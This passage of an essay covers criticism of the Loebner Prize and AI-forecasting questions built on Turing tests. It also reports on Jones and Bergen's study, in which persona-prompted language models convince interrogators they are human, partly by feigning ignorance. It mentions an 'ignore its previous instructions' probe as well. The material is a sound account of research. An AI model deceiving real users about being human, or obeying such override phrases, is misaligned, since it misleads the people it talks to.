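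### A prize for discoveries

Shieber did not think better rules would save the contest. His evidence was the Message Understanding Conferences, an annual evaluation of language-processing systems sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Many years of effort had gone into designing restricted-task tests for these conferences, yet over the last several of them entrants had moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as keyword-spotting and template-matching, because these worked better on a limited test in the short term. Shieber concluded that any test based on behaviour would either be too difficult to offer a prize for or reward "incidentals", meaning tricks that suit the test and little else.

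This is a better argument than the one about Leonardo because it rests on something that happened to people who worked in the field. The Loebner Prize's problems therefore could not be blamed on amateurs or on a committee with little experience of AI.

Shieber suggested that Loebner spend his money on a prize for discoveries instead. Researchers would check a result, and a committee of eminent thinkers from several fields would decide whether it brought Turing's goal nearer. A result could qualify even if it did not improve a program's score in conversation today. The committee would make an award only for a result that deserved it.

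Loebner replied that anyone was free to fund a different prize, and that he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize". He was right that it was his money, but the joke does not answer the point about incidentals. He could have objected that a committee has to guess which results will matter decades later, and experts often guess wrong. A contest at least allows an unknown programmer to win without first persuading an expert that the idea is good.

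Shieber later took a more favorable view of competitions. Science (2015) quotes him on plans for a new set of AI challenges, which he wanted to be "qualitatively beyond the current level of AI" but not as far beyond it as space flight was beyond the technology of Leonardo's day. Cohn, writing for the OECD, cites his view in 2016 that the full Turing test was still too hard to be a reasonable goal for a prize.

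### Dennett's school figures

Dennett chaired the committee for the second, third and fourth contests and tried to reform the competition. In a passage from his book *Brainchildren* that Salon quotes, he wrote that the best laboratories did not enter because passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science". He and Danny Bobrow proposed a preliminary round, which he likened to the "school figures" in ice-skating competitions, the set exercises that test a skater's technique. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or deal with arguments that leave a premise unstated. For example, someone who hears "Rex is a dog, so keep him away from the cat" has to supply the premise that dogs chase cats. Only programs that did well would go on to the conversations with judges.

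The proposal targeted abilities the winners lacked. PC Therapist swapped pronouns without identifying what they referred to, and A.L.I.C.E., a few years later, kept no record of the conversation to search for a pronoun's referent. Dennett expected the new round to remove most of the hobbyists and make the contest "worth winning (and not too embarrassing to lose)".

Loebner refused, as he was able to do because his gift required that the rules be acceptable to him as well as to the Cambridge Center. Dennett told Salon that Loebner would not even consider postponing the contest for a year or so to make it respectable. Loebner called himself "rabid" about holding the contest every year, but pointed out that the committee had unanimously accepted that condition.

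Dennett then resigned because he saw nothing left for a chairman to do once Loebner had dismissed a carefully worked-out proposal. The rest of the committee left too. Loebner (2001) told the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in an email that he had also wanted to change the test, by adding robotics, and that the committee had refused. He announced the audio-visual condition for the gold medal after the committee left. Both men therefore wanted to change Turing's test, but Dennett wanted a more rigorous test of language while Loebner wanted to test other abilities as well.

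In 2003 Dennett, still bitter, told Salon that you do not enter a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain if the first car to drive off the cliff wins. Sundman thought this exaggerated the danger, because a losing program risks only embarrassment. One of his readers, Stefan Krzywicki, replied in Salon that the real loss was time. He asked whether a writer would enter a contest won by the first author to reach 10,000 words, even if the words were just a list.

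Later organisers did introduce a preliminary round of set questions, including the one about the friend called Bob who liked tennis. The round was much easier than Dennett had in mind, but it tested whether a program could remember a fact for a few minutes. Harder exercises would probably have produced better winners for a while, but it is doubtful that they would have kept out tricks. Cohn notes that statistical methods did far better than anticipated on the Winograd schemas, a later set of pronoun puzzles meant to defeat such methods.

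Dennett's last comment on the contest, in his foreword to the anthology by Epstein and colleagues, was milder. He called it a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test, but also a "fascinating adventure". He wrote that the contests, and the "contests about the contests", had brought out important observations that nobody had expected about what machines can do and how subtle their thinking might be. This praise should not carry too much weight, because a foreword to a book by the contest's first director is not the place for a harsh verdict. It is also less of a reversal than it seems, since Dennett had told Shieber in the early 1990s that the contest would teach people little about AI for a long time but something about human foibles.

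### Minsky's counter-prize

In 1995 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, noticed a clause in the contest rules under which using the term "Loebner Competition" without permission could get the prize revoked. He posted a message to two Usenet discussion groups, hoping that someone would break the rule so that Loebner would "revoke his stupid prize" and save some money. According to Salon, which quotes the message, Minsky offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to do it. He would explain the rules of his own prize after awarding it, and in the meantime anyone could advertise the "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" without paying a licence fee.

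Loebner replied at once that the best way to get him to revoke the prize was to win it. A few days later he thought of a better answer. The contest would end when a program won the gold medal, so the winner would have made him stop, and Minsky would be honour-bound to pay that person $100. Loebner reasoned that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. He said so in a press release and listed Minsky on his website, where the name remained in 2003. The logic is poor, because awarding a prize is not the same as revoking it, but it was a very effective reply to Minsky, who had invited everyone to use his name in advertising.

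Neil Bishop, who organised the 2002 contest, asked Minsky for permission to honour his work at the event. Bishop told Salon that Minsky berated him for working with Loebner, then agreed and asked him to warn Loebner that Minsky's lawyer would sue for libel and defamation unless Minsky's name was removed from Loebner's site immediately. The article gives only Bishop's account because Minsky did not answer Sundman's emails.

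Minsky's post called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" but gave no reasons for considering it unproductive or a publicity campaign. Shieber had given reasons the year before, when he distinguished publicity from public understanding and explained why yearly contests reward tricks. The rest of Minsky's post, including his $100 offer, was mockery. The post may still have had more effect than Shieber's paper on what people chose to work on. Sundman thought that after it, no graduate student at a leading university could have told a professor that their goal was to win the Loebner Prize.

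### Sundman's defence

Sundman suspected that the critics objected to the contest because it embarrassed them. He admitted he was predisposed to like Loebner, and he had recently published a novella that made fun of laboratories like Minsky's. In Salon he recalled that thirty years earlier Minsky and other researchers had declared that they would solve the problem of AI in less than a decade. Now a public contest showed every year how wrong they had been. He thought researchers had lost interest in the Turing test because they had found they could not pass it, and he admired Loebner for keeping the contest open to hackers and eccentrics who had no standing in the field.

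The charge of overpromising is fair, and Shieber had made it too, though he blamed the press more than the researchers. The rest of the argument is weaker. Most of the programs on show came from amateurs, so their failures were weak evidence of how good the laboratories' programs were. Still, a laboratory with a program that could really converse, like Dennett's hypothetical Ferrari, would have had little to fear from PC Therapist.

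Sundman also predicted that a program built on canned replies would pass the Turing test before any system that understood language. No such program ever won the silver medal. In August 1991, before the first final, The Guardian reported that the contest's organisers were "confident that within 10 to 20 years a system will pass". Twenty years later, in the 2011 final at Exeter, every judge picked out the computer in every round.

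## Turing-test milestones in AI forecasting

Forecasting websites now collect predictions like the one the Loebner organisers made in 1991, but with written conditions, set beforehand, for judging whether they were right. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, calls these conditions resolution criteria and requires them for every question. If a question asks for a date, each user spreads a probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these into a community forecast. The headline figure is the median, the date by which the community gives the event an even chance of happening. The site also shows the range containing the middle half of the probability. Once an event meets the conditions, Metaculus resolves the question and scores the forecasters. If the outcome can't be settled, it can resolve the question as "ambiguous".

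A forecast's score depends on the question's resolution criteria, whatever the title suggests. The answer to a question about general AI can therefore depend on a detail, such as which kind of Turing test the machine has to pass.

### A criterion from a defunct prize

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI. The question opened in January of that year, and a system has to meet four criteria:

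1. It reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas.
3. It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

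The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* notes that a single system must have all four skills and be able to explain how it works.

Winograd schemas are puzzles in which the solver must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", for example, it takes common sense to tell what "it" means. Cohn reports that statistical programs did unexpectedly well on these puzzles.

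The Loebner criterion was out of date almost from the start, because the contest had dropped its judges the year before and never ran again. The words "would win" don't require the contest to still be running, but somebody has to decide what a silver-medal test would look like. Metaculus's administrators consulted the contest's old transcripts. They noted that judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, and concluded that the criterion meant "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". In an adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask whatever is most likely to expose the machine.

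This is stricter than the contest often was. The 1991 organisers chose judges who knew little about computing, and the San Diego panel came from the media. The administrators' wording does not specify how long the conversations should last or how much a judge needs to know.

After reading the transcripts of the 2018 Loebner final, at least one forecaster argued in 2023 that the silver test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it, whereas an exam or a video game does not adapt to the system being tested.

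Other questions depend on the medal more directly. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after the last contest. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. They put a 0.5 per cent probability on dates after 2100, even though the contest has stopped and may well never award a silver medal. They were probably forecasting when a program would be good enough to win one. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

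Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted far more interest, with 791 forecasters and a final estimate of 60 per cent. In December 2024 it was closed to predictions and awaiting resolution. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters expected somebody to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) 1.3 years after the test is passed.

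According to The Decoder, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had made forecasts. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, with 747 forecasters. The median then moved later, to 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and to 17 October 2027 by late October. January 2026 passed with the question still open. In the second half of 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, with a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029.

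These dates are hard to interpret because the question resolves only when a system meets all four criteria, and the median doesn't show which one forecasters expect to be met last. It could be the SAT criterion rather than the Turing test, since developers seldom publish their training data and an outsider could struggle to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Some forecasters also suspect that others ignore the criteria and predict when AGI will arrive by their own definition.

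### Passing with a persona

Large language models have now passed a version of the Turing test that no Loebner entrant passed. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having released the first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness.

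The interrogator had five minutes to question a human and a machine on a split screen, then had to choose which was human. A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it over the real person, so guessing would produce 50 per cent. The median round had eight messages.

The researchers instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. In some rounds they also gave it a persona prompt, an instruction to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak program.

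| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is lenient when the number of rounds is small. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its 76 rounds with Prolific participants, which was not significantly below chance. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona doesn't depend on this rule, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

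The longer rounds partly address the complaint that five minutes is too short. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and 205 new participants had to use the full 15 minutes. If the four judges in a 2018-style Loebner final decided independently and GPT-5 fooled each at the rate it achieved here, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of fooling at least two, which is enough for silver.

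Those judges had 25 minutes, however, and the Metaculus administrators want judges who are well informed and trying hard to expose the machine. The interrogators in the study made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Participants who reported knowing more about language models did no better, though such knowledge is not the same as practice in exposing machines.

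Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a language model with a persona. Players identified the bots only 60 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a three-party test in Finnish, in which each participant was both judge and human respondent at once.

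The persona prompt has a lot in common with the Loebner personas. Like Eugene Goostman, the character is young, and nobody expects long or learned answers from it. The researchers chose it after testing five prompts on seven models. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, so the difference of 37 percentage points must come from its behavior, which a person had specified. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

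Jones and Bergen do not think the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the prompted behaviour into a model. To pass, a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, which they think "cheap tricks" alone cannot achieve.

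Comparing a machine with a real person is a rigorous test only if the interrogator asks probing questions, and the most common reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error. They judged ELIZA to be the human, over a real person, in almost a quarter of its five-minute rounds, often because its rudeness or apparent sarcasm did not fit what they expected of an AI. Elbot had fooled Loebner Prize judges with a similar act.

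Still, GPT-4.5 had a real ability to converse, which the Loebner winners lacked. Eugene's persona excused the program's failure to understand questions, while the persona prompt mostly hides how much a model knows and how formally it would otherwise write. GPT-4.5 also composed its replies instead of choosing canned ones, so follow-up questions were much less likely to expose it. The prompt is still a trick, so a milestone that counts this result reflects somebody's skill in choosing a character as well as the model's ability to converse.

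### Capable systems that would fail

The same experiments show how a capable system can miss the milestone. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it is far more capable. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would.

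A success from September 2026 shows that some abilities have little to do with passing for a person. *Astra та Opus пройшли тест Тюрінга* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the developer Carter Leffen asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find and decipher an unsolved message in a database of traffic from Enigma, the German wartime cipher machine. Astra searched archives for clues, built a simulator of the machine and recovered a text that had puzzled researchers since 2005. Frode Weierud, the retired engineer who maintains the database, confirmed the solution and wrote that a human researcher would have needed weeks or months for what Astra did in two days.

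The Ukrainian headline translates as "Astra and Opus passed the Turing test", which is a joke about Turing's work on Enigma. Nobody had asked either model to pass for human, and a judge who saw one finish weeks of archive work in two days would immediately know it was a machine.

Developers also have reasons not to build a model that can pass as human. In Manifold's prediction market *AGI When?*, people bet play money on the year when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. In 2026 one trader sold their shares and called the market "fundamentally flawed", arguing that companies would keep their best models from appearing human and so delay any answer by years. Other forecasters have pointed out that a judge could identify a commercial model by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it would refuse with a stiff lecture that few people would give.

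The trader's claim of "years" looks exaggerated for short tests, since Jones and Bergen needed only a paragraph of instructions to make commercial models pose as people. In an adversarial test, though, a judge can look for the refusals and habits that training left. Removing them would take work that wouldn't make the model more useful to most customers.

### Waiting for someone to run the test

The Loebner contest has ended, so even a system that could pass might have no test to take. Jones and Bergen ran the closest replacement, but they used shorter conversations and did not choose judges for their expertise. A trader on Manifold called their first result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test, or soon would, but noted that it came from five-minute conversations and the market required at least two hours. If a forecast depends on a particular event being held, its date may reflect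 when somebody found the money and the judges more than when the ability appeared.

Metaculus has a harder question, on the first "general" AI, that partly avoids this problem. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test among other things, and its median in the second half of 2026 was November 2030. The copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists three ways to resolve it, whichever comes first:

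- Somebody demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
- The developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system can meet them.
- A committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does.

Only the demonstration requires someone to run the test, while the other two routes rely on someone's judgement. Weintraub's advertisements for PC Therapist after the 1991 contest show why a developer's word may not be enough, although this comparison is an inference and does not appear in the question. The committee is the better safeguard, but forecasters then have to predict its opinion as well as the technology.

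### Long tests with informed judges

The best defence of these milestones is that a sufficiently demanding Turing test would be hard to pass with tricks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the test by 2029, under rules that call for two-hour interviews. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) also requires long conversations, and judges who know the subject. Manifold's draft rules, which draw on both, add that the human participants must try their best to show that they are human, so both they and the judges are working against the machine.

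These rules would remove most of what Loebner Prize winners relied on, whether or not they were written with that contest in mind. A two-hour conversation would exhaust a program's canned replies and give a judge time to check whether a partner remembers what it said about itself. An informed judge would be less likely to mistake an evasive answer for wit. Confederates who tried to prove they were human would be harder to confuse with a program than those who merely chatted.

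In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader argued that little short of true AGI could pass such a test. Another called it useless, since many humans would fail if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines. Judges at the 1991 Loebner Prize did mistake a human, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. Such mistakes make the test unreliable more than too hard, because when a judge compares a machine with a person, a person who seems mechanical improves the machine's chances.

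Forecasters disagree widely about when a machine will pass a Turing test. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test in time. That month, the median on Metaculus's question about a long, informed, adversarial test was 10 May 2029, with three-quarters of the probability before October 2033. This implies a chance of between 50 and 75 per cent by the end of 2029 for a similar test. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* shows that in November 2025 traders on a related market gave only a 52 per cent chance of a machine passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test. Different crowds and small differences in the rules may explain the gap, but anyone who quotes one of these figures as the date of human-level AI should know how much the others differ.

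A stricter test also makes it more likely that important changes will come before a machine passes. A judge needs only one reliable sign to tell a machine from a person, and such signs could remain long after AI has transformed the economy. An AI that did most office work, for example, might still be too fast or too consistent to pass for a clerk. The reverse could also happen if regulation or high costs kept a machine that passed from having much economic effect. Some forecasters who raise these objections would rather predict economic growth or the world's energy use, which statisticians already measure every year. A persona prompt can't raise economic growth, though growth may lag well behind what AI can do.
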